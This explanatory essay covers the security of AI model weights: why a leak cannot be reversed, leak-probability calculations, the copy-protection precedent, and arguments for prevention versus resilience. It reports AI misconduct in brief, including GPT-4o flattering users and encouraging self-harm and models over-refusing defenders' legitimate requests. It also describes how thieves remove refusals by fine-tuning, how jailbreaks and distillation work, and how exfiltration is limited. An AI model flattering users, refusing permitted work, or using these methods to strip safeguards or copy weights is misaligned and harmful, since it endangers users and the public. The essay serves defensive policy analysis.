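# Why a leak of AI model weights cannot be undone, and how far to rely on preventing one

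## Model weights and the two ways to defend against their misuse

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is in practice a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and they are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware and software can run the model without asking the company that made it.

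This matters because the most capable models are becoming useful to people who mean harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than a hundred expert contributors, describes how several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Many of these safeguards depend on the company keeping the weights to itself, and nobody can call back a leaked copy.

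A defender can work on prevention, which makes a leak less likely, and on preparation, which makes a leak less harmful. Both draw on the same money and attention, and people still disagree about how to divide these between the two.

### The file

An AI company also has training data, source code and designs to protect. RAND (2024), an American research institute, gives two reasons for singling out the weights in its study of how to secure them. The first is that they are the product of everything spent on developing the model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023, not counting the research behind them. Anyone who wants to rebuild the weights has to repeat the work. The second reason is that someone who steals the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the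 calculation that uses the weights, to run the model. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The other reason is practical. An engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in their head, and nobody can do that with the weights. A developer can store each weight in one byte, so a model with one trillion weights needs

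1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte.

That fits on a pocket-sized drive. Actual file sizes vary with the precision the developer chooses. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to the company's *Kimi K3* page. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight.

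Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours. A thief who copies at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice needs a little over nine days. RAND says the file's size helps the defender, because a company can more easily spot or block such a large transfer. Most uses of a model also don't require reading out the whole file, so the company can put it behind interfaces that resist copying. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far the company can isolate it.

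### Using the service and holding the file

Most people who use a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) have hosted access, which means the model runs on the company's servers. They send text through an app, or from their own software through an interface called an API, and receive the model's answers but not its weights. Some companies also let customers adjust a model for their own purposes, still on the company's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer keeps some control before that point and none after.

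A developer loses the following over any copy that gets out, whether it published the file or somebody took it:

- It can no longer monitor use. On its own servers it can scan what people ask and look for signs that somebody is preparing an attack. It sees nothing of what happens on another person's machine.
- It can no longer ban anyone. A hosted service can check who its customers are and cut off those who break the rules, but the holder of a copy has no account to close.
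- It can no longer count on refusals. Hosted models turn down dangerous requests partly because of their training and partly because separate filter programs block harmful questions and answers. The holder of a copy can leave out the filters and train the refusals away.
- It can no longer push out updates. When somebody finds a new trick for getting round the safeguards, the company can fix a hosted model for every user at once. The fix reaches a copy only if the holder installs it.
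- It can no longer withdraw the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate that a developer cannot withdraw open weights once they are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Websites that host models can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues judge that this deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else saved or reposted.

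A leak can weaken the hosted service too. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use a model they can examine directly to find flaws in similar models that a company still keeps on its own servers.

### Fine-tuning, and why refusals do not survive it

Fine-tuning means training a model further, on a fairly small set of examples, after its main training. As in the main training, developers run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the one they want, adjust the weights to bring it closer, and repeat. Companies use fine-tuning to make models refuse dangerous requests. They collect such requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model until it is likely to refuse requests of that kind. Other people use fine-tuning for harmless purposes, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or to a minority language.

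A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, and anyone who holds the file can change those weights. The holder can reverse the refusal training by training the model on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers. They don't need to teach it any biology or hacking, because it acquired that knowledge in its main training, and refusal training leaves most of it in place. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, this takes a relatively small number of examples, and the model keeps its full capabilities. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can hope only to make the work burdensome.

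Hosted models have a milder version of the same problem. Cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, get past their refusals, and some researchers have undone safeguards through the companies' own fine-tuning services. But a company can monitor for these methods and block them.

A more promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot easily bring out knowledge that a model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times better than protections that developers add after training. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one on gpt-oss in which it did not work. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove skill at attacking computers without removing skill at defending them. Until that is known,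 defenders should assume that anyone who obtains a leaked model can use all of its capabilities.

### Theft and public leak

A theft gives one party a copy of the weights, while a public leak lets anyone download them. A public leak has the same practical result as an open-weight release, except that the developer did not choose it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model whose leak the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but this is limited reassurance because a competent thief has good reason to keep quiet.

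Stolen weights do not always become public. An intelligence service that has gone to great trouble to get a rival's model may gain little by releasing it to everyone else. *AI Security Priorities* describes the danger that a thief will strip the model's safeguards and pass it on, turning the theft into a public leak.

A leaked model that its developer never meant to publish may be more dangerous than one released deliberately. The developer of an open-weight model can first test what happens when people tamper with it, or release it to small groups. A company that intends to keep its model on its own servers has less reason to do either. Bengio and colleagues add that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones.

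### Denial, outmatching and resilience

Suppose a water utility's control software has flaws that nobody has noticed, and a new frontier model can find them.

Denial means keeping attackers from obtaining the model at all. The developer guards the weights file and screens its customers so that people who want to break into the utility can't use the model to do it. Outmatching means having stronger AI than the attackers, or making better use of it. The utility's engineers use a newer model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers with an older model find them. Resilience is the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, with or without AI. The utility keeps offline backups and staff who can work the pumps by hand, so a successful attack disrupts it for a day instead of cutting off clean water for two weeks.

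Denial belongs to prevention, while outmatching and resilience make up preparation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction between efforts to influence which AI systems people build and how these spread, and efforts to reduce the damage at a given level of spread. Guarding the weights is only one part of denial. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that the usual programme also includes tracking advanced chips and building safeguards into the models that people can use.

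Outmatching and resilience are easy to confuse because both can involve AI. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues classify that as resilience. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the measure would still work if the attacker had the better model. Offline backups would still work, and so would, for the most part, a stockpile of protective equipment for a pandemic, one of Toner's examples. Trying to find software flaws before attackers do might well not work.

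Outmatching therefore depends on denial. A defender can be ahead only while attackers lack the newest model. If a thief takes that model, the defender is at best level with the attackers until the next one arrives. Toner thinks that using, say, a GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of a wider effort. Resilience does not depend on a lead, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

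### When the defenders restrict their own AI

So far the comparison has been between models, but an attack also depends on what each side lets its model do, and this may differ a great deal. Organisations often give their own AI narrow tasks and require a person to approve its actions, because a mistake inside a live hospital network or power grid can do as much damage as an intruder, or because they do not yet trust the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) documents this pattern among AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Developers generally confine defensive agents to lower-risk work such as sorting alerts, whereas offensive agents more often chain their steps into a complete attack. These are mostly research systems, so the contrast only suggests how real attackers might operate. Safety training can further handicap defenders. Tests in *Defensive Refusal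 Bias* (2026) showed that models that refuse dangerous requests also refuse some legitimate requests from defenders.

Whoever steals the weights works under none of these limits. They can remove the refusals, skip the approvals and let the model run. A defender may therefore be weaker in practice even with a better model, and almost certainly is with an identical one. These restrictions are sensible, but they reduce how much outmatching can contribute. Unless resilience makes up the difference, defenders have to rely more on preventing a leak.

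Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who favour resilience, object to putting the burden on denial. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call denial brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint". Their main worry is a breakthrough that makes capable models cheap to train, but the description fits a leak just as well, because years of successful protection do nothing to limit the damage once one copy is out. Someone who favours denial can accept all of that and still reply that no other defence is ready for the worst dangers.

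## Why denial fails all at once

The charge that denial is brittle rests on four premises, and critics do not contest them all equally.

1. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. A second uranium centrifuge costs about as much as the first, but a second copy of the weights costs a drive and a few hours, so price puts no limit on how many people can hold one. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a server's memory, a competitor can reuse a stolen model at negligible extra cost. Hardly anyone disputes this about the file. Running the model is another matter, because one the size of Kimi K3 needs equipment that few people own.

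2. Nobody can call back a copy. This is what makes the failure permanent, since a leak that the developer could reverse would amount to an outage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, has risks spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are out. Among the responses it proposes are tools to trace harmful models in circulation back to their origin, which may identify a culprit but remove no copies. Critics accept that copies are permanent. They question how long an old copy stays dangerous.

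3. The developer's controls do not travel with the file. Google gives this as its reason for guarding weights in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks. Removing the refusals is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another that took roughly a hundred training examples. The main ground for dispute is how far filtering the training data would leave the thief less to unlock.

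4. Later attackers need not repeat the theft. The first thief may need the skill of an intelligence service, while the second person needs only a link. This premise turns one failure into many attackers. It is also the most contested of the four, because it holds only if the thief passes the file on or loses control of it.

If all four hold, the number of hostile parties who can use the model jumps from roughly zero to the number with suitable hardware, and it does not come down again.

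### Defences that fail by degrees

Most security measures regularly fail in small ways, and the people who run them plan for this. Export controls on advanced AI chips are an example. Each smuggled chip supplies one buyer, and the next buyer has to pay for another chip and risk its seizure. If customs officers stop nine chips in ten, smugglers get a tenth of the computing power they wanted. But a security team that stops nine in ten attempts to steal a model's weights will, on average, lose the whole model on the tenth attempt.

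The controls on a hosted model can also be partly effective. An attacker who loses an account keeps only the answers already received, and a jailbreak that works one day may stop working the next.

Flaws in ordinary software cause damage gradually and are also repaired gradually. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms a frontier model that can find software flaws. It notes that a fix protects only the users who install it, and many install fixes slowly. Months may pass before most of a vendor's customers are safe. But each installation leaves fewer users exposed, while no comparable process reduces the number of copies of a leaked model.

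One incident in 2026 involved both kinds of failure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but by then it had affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A hacking gang later claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed a breach but did not answer questions about the gang's claims. Removing the code repaired LiteLLM, but if the gang does have the data, Mercor cannot get it back, and a developer could not get back stolen weights either.

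Denial as a whole can also fail gradually, without any theft. Toner's objection to it starts from the falling cost of reproducing a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models this by having each actor compare the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and stopping them can take more effort than the authorities can sustain, even if the policy does not change.

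Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is another gradual route. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that it bypasses the protections companies have paid for to secure their weights. The copier collects answers one at a time through accounts, which the company can close as it finds them. But the result is a new weights file, which its holder can publish like any other.

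Denial can fail gradually, as a capability becomes cheaper, or suddenly, through theft. Defenders can track falling costs and forecast roughly when a capability will become cheap, but a theft comes without such warning, and the developer may not learn of it for some time afterwards.

### The chance of at least one leak

The leak rate, L, is the chance per unit of time that the weights get out, given that they have not yet. Where several organisations hold dangerous models, L is the sum of their separate rates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of ways to release a model, extends this rule to an adversary who may steal a model, distil one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. If these routes are independent, their rates add up.

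To get from a rate to a probability, divide a period of length t into n short slices. The chance of a leak in any one slice is about Lt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − Lt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−Lt). Hence

chance of at least one leak by time t = 1 − e^(−Lt).

This number can only rise with time. Mathematicians call the leaked state absorbing, because a system that enters it never leaves.

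Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of a leak in any year. The 5% is an illustration and not an estimate. It corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.95), or about 0.051 a year, so L for the four together is about 0.205. Over five years Lt is about 1.026, and

1 − e^(−1.026) ≈ 0.64.

A direct calculation gives the same result. Four developers over five years make 20 developer-years, each with a 95% chance of passing without a leak, so the chance of no leak at all is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At least one leak within five years is therefore more likely than not, even though each company looks fairly safe in any given year.

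The time that attackers have the model matters as well as the chance that they get it. A leak after s years leaves 5 − s years of exposure. Averaged over all the possible dates, including the chance of no leak at all, the expected exposure over a period T is

T − (1 − e^(−LT))/L = 5 − 0.64/0.205 ≈ 1.87 years,

or about 22 months. Now suppose that failures were just as frequent but the defender could repair each one in a month. Five years would bring about one failure, since LT is about 1.03, and so about one month of exposure. The developers' security is the same in both cases. The whole difference, a factor of about 22, comes from the fact that nobody can undo a leak.

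| Yearly chance for each of the four developers | Chance of a leak within five years | Expected exposure if a leak is permanent | Expected exposure if each failure takes a month to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 22 months | 1 month |
| 2.5% | 40% | 13 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.26% | 5% | 6 to 7 weeks | under 2 days |

Halving every developer's yearly chance of a leak cuts the five-year chance of at least one leak only from 64% to 40%. The expected number of leaks does halve, but some of the prevented leaks would have been second or third ones, which matter less than the first. To keep the five-year chance to about 5%, each developer has to cut its yearly chance nearly twentyfold, to about 0.26%.

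All four developers also have to reach 0.26%. If three do and the fourth stays at 5%, the five-year chance of at least one leak is still about 26%. Google likewise says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. No single company controls L, which grows as more companies reach the dangerous capability. Eight developers at 5% each would have an 87% chance of at least one leak in five years.

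When the leak rates are unknown, five years without a leak are only limited evidence that they are low. Even if each of the four developers had a 5% chance of a leak every year, they would have a 36% chance of getting through five years safely. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of a leak in the sixth year would still be about 19%, the same as in the first.

### What the assumptions leave out

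These figures assume that the developers' failures are independent, the rates stay constant, and all four models are equally dangerous. Commey's model also assumes independence and constant rates, and Commey states that it excludes common shocks, which are events that hit several actors at once.

One event could plausibly expose several developers at once. Mercor sold data to several rival companies, and The Next Web (2026) pointed to the risk that one breach at a shared supplier can expose all of them. The reports concerned training data and project details, not weights. But developers may share other suppliers, and a flaw in server software that several of them use could let the same thief into each.

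Such shocks lower the chance of a leak if they replace part of the developers' separate risks, and raise it if they add to them. If four developers each have a 5% yearly chance of a leak and fail independently, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 64%. If each developer's yearly chance stays at 5% but all four can only fail together, the five-year chance falls to 23%, the same as for one developer. If half of each developer's rate comes from a shared cause, it is about 47%. But a shared weakness that nobody had counted adds to the separate risks, and one with its own 5% yearly chance raises the five-year figure from 64% to 72%.

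For a given risk per developer, correlated security failures make it less likely that any model leaks, but they make a leak worse when it happens. If failures are independent, a thief may take one company's model while three others remain safe, and defenders can still use the best of those. If all four are stolen at once, the attackers have every model that the defenders have.

The chance of a leak over the whole period depends on the sum of the rates, whatever order they come in, so the general formula replaces Lt with that sum. If each developer's yearly chance climbs from 1% in the first year to 9% in the fifth, in equal steps, the five-year chance is again about 64%. The leak tends to come later than it would at a constant rate, so the exposure is shorter. Real rates could rise as more capable models attract more capable thieves, or fall as companies improve their security.

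The formula probably inflates the figures most by assuming that the models are equally dangerous, so that losing the fourth-best is as serious as losing the best. If only one developer has a model that can do serious harm, the relevant figure is the 23% for a single company. Exposure also effectively ends once attackers can download an equally good model that a developer has chosen to publish, which the 22-month figure leaves out.

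Commey's own baseline errs in the other direction. It applies a one-time penalty to any policy of publishing weights, because nobody can recall the copies, but none to controlled access, though Commey varies this in other runs. On the numbers above, keeping the weights private would still leave a 64% chance of a similar loss within five years. Controlled access has some value because it postpones that loss and may avoid it, but its penalty should not be zero.

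### The precedent from copy protection

The music and film industries faced a version of this problem a generation ago. In 2002 Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why they expected copy protection to keep failing. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share copies, from cassettes passed between friends to file-sharing programs.

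"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" assumes that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. It follows that protection can be useless even if most people cannot break it. Once one expert defeats it, everyone else can download the result, so later attackers need not repeat the theft.

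Biddle and colleagues called a protection system weak if breaking one player also opened all the others, which they named "break-once, break everywhere". Their example was the scrambling system on DVDs. Once somebody worked out how to defeat it, code for doing so spread to websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

Manufacturers responded by building systems that they could update after a break. An update can protect the next film, but not films that people have already copied. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* reports that hackers have cracked every version of Denuvo, a later protection system for video games that people once thought invincible. One person did much of the cracking, and the time needed to break a version fell from weeks or months to days or hours.

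Giving each machine its own key does not limit the damage from a theft of model weights, because every copy of the model contains the same weights. Biddle argued on a cryptography mailing list in September 2002 that Microsoft's planned Palladium security hardware would keep a break local. Each machine would guard its own secret with its own key, so breaking into one would reveal nothing about the next. David Wagner (2002), a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that this depends on the application, since it works for a password that exists on only one machine but not where every machine holds the same valuable thing. *CloakLM* describes companies running long-lived, unchanging copies of a model across rented processors, shared data centres and distant regions. Separate keys make each of these sites harder to steal from, but a thief who succeeds at any one of them has the entire model.

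Copy protection is good evidence about what happens to a popular file after it escapes, but much weaker evidence about whether a well-guarded file will escape in the first place. Biddle and colleagues were writing about works sold to thousands or millions of anonymous customers, and they expressly set aside military and industrial secrets, which are not usually widely distributed. A film studio has to put protected copies in its customers' homes, where anyone can take their time trying to break the protection. The customers of a hosted AI model never receive a copy, so the assumption that some users will always have one does not apply.

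Biddle and colleagues thought that how well protection worked depended on how fast copies spread. Even the most sophisticated protection would be ineffective if copies reached every interested user instantly, while weak protection would work very well if people shared files only within isolated circles. Real networks lie somewhere between, and the researchers called for measurements of how fast files move through them. File size was one of the things that slowed copying in 2002, when only a very determined or price-sensitive user would download a film that cost a few dollars to rent. A weights file of a terabyte or more, which also needs expensive hardware, faces a similar obstacle today, though for films the obstacle lasted only until home connections became fast enough.

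## The case for preventing the leak at almost any cost

A company can change a stolen password the same day, but it cannot undo a leak of model weights. If a thief would do the same damage each day with either, preventing the theft of a model that stays dangerous for even one year is worth 365 times as much as preventing the theft of the password.

The number of people who get a copy also matters. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never make one, but a few would, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls these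 few the apocalyptic residual, and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people and that no punishment would deter them.

Suppose, then, that each holder of a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for mass murder. If an intelligence service steals the model and gives a thousand people access, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.1%. If a million people download it, the chance is

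1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Not everyone who has the file will have the equipment and skill to use it, which lowers the second figure. But people who want to do harm are more likely than others to seek out a copy, which raises it.

Removing some of the copies after a leak would do little to reduce the risk. Nobody knows whether it would take one determined attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. If each power of ten in that range is about equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers removes only 5 or 10% of the risk, by Bostrom's estimate. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of copies, for instance by getting websites to delete them, so most of the benefit has to come from stopping the first copy.

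Some people who accept this argument want developers to guard dangerous weights far more strictly, while others want nobody to create such weights yet.

### Keeping the weights from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating powerful AI much as governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They propose restraining rival states with the threat of sabotage and, because terrorists are less predictable, limiting what terrorists can do. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, developers would guard their weights and research, and companies that host models would screen customers and block dangerous requests.

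The argument depends on attackers having the advantage. A new pathogen can spread while scientists are still working on a treatment. The software that runs power grids and water systems may go without fixes for years, because the systems cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Where defenders have the advantage, Hendrycks and colleagues want the technology to spread widely.

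They have some support on computer security from a working draft by Educated Guesswork (July 2026), which also judges that the current situation favours attackers and may continue to do so. On biology, they point to models without safeguards that already outscore experts on virology tests. Those tests measure knowledge, and someone making a weapon also needs to do the laboratory work. To show what a group could manage without AI, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

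Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. A superpower can already kill on that scale and has a lot to lose by doing so. Publication would give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely to make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

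This affects how much security they ask for. They want companies to withstand well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle, but not the most capable states. Even these advocates of prevention think keeping those states out isn't worth it, because it could take years and would drive away foreign staff. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

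One weakness of their plan is that weights stolen by a state are only as safe as that state's security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to share an interest in keeping model weights from terrorists, and cite the American programme that helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Russia's stockpile was no secret, whereas a government that has secretly stolen a model cannot easily ask its victim to help guard it. The deterrence part of the strategy makes such thefts harder to rule out, because it relies on states being able to spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects.

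### Whether anyone can guard the weights

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful about keeping out even the best state hackers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks this is impossible, or that it would slow research too much to be worth the effort. He takes the doomers seriously because attackers have many ways in and enormous budgets. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he thinks weights are an unusually good thing to try to protect.

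One reason to think a leak can be prevented is that the weights are a large file, so engineers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves a data centre. Suppose a data centre could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, which is enough for more than a billion words of answers. A thief using the whole allowance would still need 100 days to remove a one-terabyte file. A service that produces video would need a much looser limit, and a thief might compress the file, but the gap between the amount of data customers need and the amount a thief needs is very large.

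Another reason is that few people need the weights file itself, even among a company's own researchers. In Brundage's sketch of success, several people have to approve any transfer of the weights out of the data centre. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data, and guards watch anyone who goes near the chips. The company hires skilled attackers to test these defences repeatedly. Some interfaces have let outsiders steal parts of a model, but Brundage regards this as a solvable technical problem.

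Bostrom also argues from precedent. Certificate authorities use secret numbers called root keys to vouch for websites, so that a browser can tell a bank's site from a forgery. Thieves could do billions of dollars of damage with a stolen root key, yet the authorities routinely keep the keys safe while billions of people rely on them. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use, but as far as he knows no terrorist group has ever possessed one.

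These cases are good evidence that a secret can be both useful and well guarded, but weights are harder to guard than root keys or warheads. A root key can stay inside a single device that does one simple job, while a popular model runs on many chips in several places. Browser makers can also stop trusting a stolen root key, and a thief can't copy a stolen warhead, but stolen weights can be copied and no one can revoke them.

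Brundage does not want this level of protection for every model. He values open-source models and would adjust the balance between security and convenience to suit each model's sensitivity. He also does not expect companies to keep most of their research ideas secret, since employees carry those in their heads. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues agree that ideas are much harder to contain than weights, although they think companies can substantially reduce the risk.

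### What security costs a company that acts alone

The main objection is that strict security slows a company down while its rivals carry on as before. Brundage largely accepts this. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and if a company divides up its information, fewer people think about each problem. When he was writing, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. A company with a three-month lead that halved its speed would lose that lead in six months, and some of its researchers might leave for the competitor.

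The company would also pay for all of the security but receive only part of the benefit. Brundage points out that if hackers steal a model and the public never finds out, the company may lose nothing, even though the theft has harmed national security. Companies therefore improve their security gradually, as far as they think they can afford, and he does not expect that to stop the best state hackers.

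He replies that companies need not each pay for the same work. Governments already fund research whose benefits spread beyond the company that does it, and countries with good nuclear security help others to improve theirs. Brundage would start with confidential computing and a set of free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Confidential computing uses chip features that keep data sealed off even from whoever operates the machine, but at the time it could not handle full-sized commercial models. He expects costs to fall with practice. Single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, made companies more secure and life easier for their staff.

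Shared research helps more with the cost of developing security tools than with the burden of using them. Researchers denied access to the weights still cannot work with them, even if the tools cost little to develop. Brundage accepts that some burden will probably remain and says nobody will know how large it is until people try. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about protecting ideas mostly agreed that the strictest measures are expensive, but disagreed about whether they are worth it. Shared research cannot remove the remaining competitive disadvantage, but a rule that binds every competitor could, because nobody would then fall behind by complying.

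### Not building the model

Brundage wants stealing the weights to cost much more than recreating them. That would deter thieves, but it would not stop anyone who can afford to train a similar model. The weights could also still leak. The chance of a leak is zero only if nobody creates the weights, and otherwise it adds up over the years. If four developers each have a 5% yearly chance of a leak, at least one leak becomes more likely than not after about 3.4 years. Cutting each developer's yearly chance to 0.26% delays that point to about 67 years.

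Sixty-seven years is probably longer than any model will stay dangerous, so very good security would answer this argument, though not the view that the model is dangerous even if nobody steals it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes that view in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expects AI far smarter than people to kill everyone unless its builders give it the right goals on the first serious attempt, and he thinks they are not on course to do so.

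In the edited copy of the essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that if careful developers build only weak, safe systems, this does nothing to stop the next developer from building a strong one. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is safe but would not prevent a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He guesses that five more organisations will gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first.

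A safe system would solve the problem only if it could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example, which he says he does not advocate, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. An AI able to do that would be powerful enough to be dangerous, so he concludes that no weak system could stop everyone else. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a reply to the essay, accepts this conclusion but argues that it would be safer for many institutions to reach the goal together than for one laboratory to plan it alone.

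Bostrom likewise thinks that one actor's caution achieves little if incautious actors then get the same technology. A leak makes this worse because they no longer have to catch up. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that a stolen model able to do AI research could keep improving itself after the theft. Testing the model before the theft would then not reveal how dangerous the stolen copy might become.

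Everyone therefore has to hold back. Yudkowsky argues that restraint by every powerful actor would only buy time unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. Three years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) described how governments might attempt something close to that in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, while people kept using today's safe systems.

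Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of cheating. Tracking chips is meant to deal with the cheating. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, since developers would keep improving their data and methods. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for three years, developers under a fixed cap could do about 23 times (2^4.5) as much. That is a strong reason to restrict research as well. But although inspectors can count chips, Brundage thinks research ideas are too burdensome to keep under control. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political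 will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Bostrom does not favour a general halt to technology, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He treats it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball at all. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's more modest proposal is to slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For AI, that could mean holding back a model until defences against its misuse are in place. He warns that this gains time but does not solve the problem where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

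## The case for planning on a leak

Holding a dangerous model back helps only if somebody uses the time to build defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who call denying access brittle, argue that relying on it makes this less likely because it draws attention to the model and away from the places an attack would hit. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that relying on denial may also draw money away from upgrading computer infrastructure.

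Their case starts from the same fact as the case for prevention, which is that a leak is permanent. If a barrier may well fail and nobody can rebuild it, the defences that matter most are those still working the day after. Suppose that a leak gives a hundred criminal groups a model that can break into hospital networks. If lack of the model was all that stopped them, all hundred succeed. If each hospital also has three independent safeguards, and each safeguard stops half of the attempts, the number that succeed is

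100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5.

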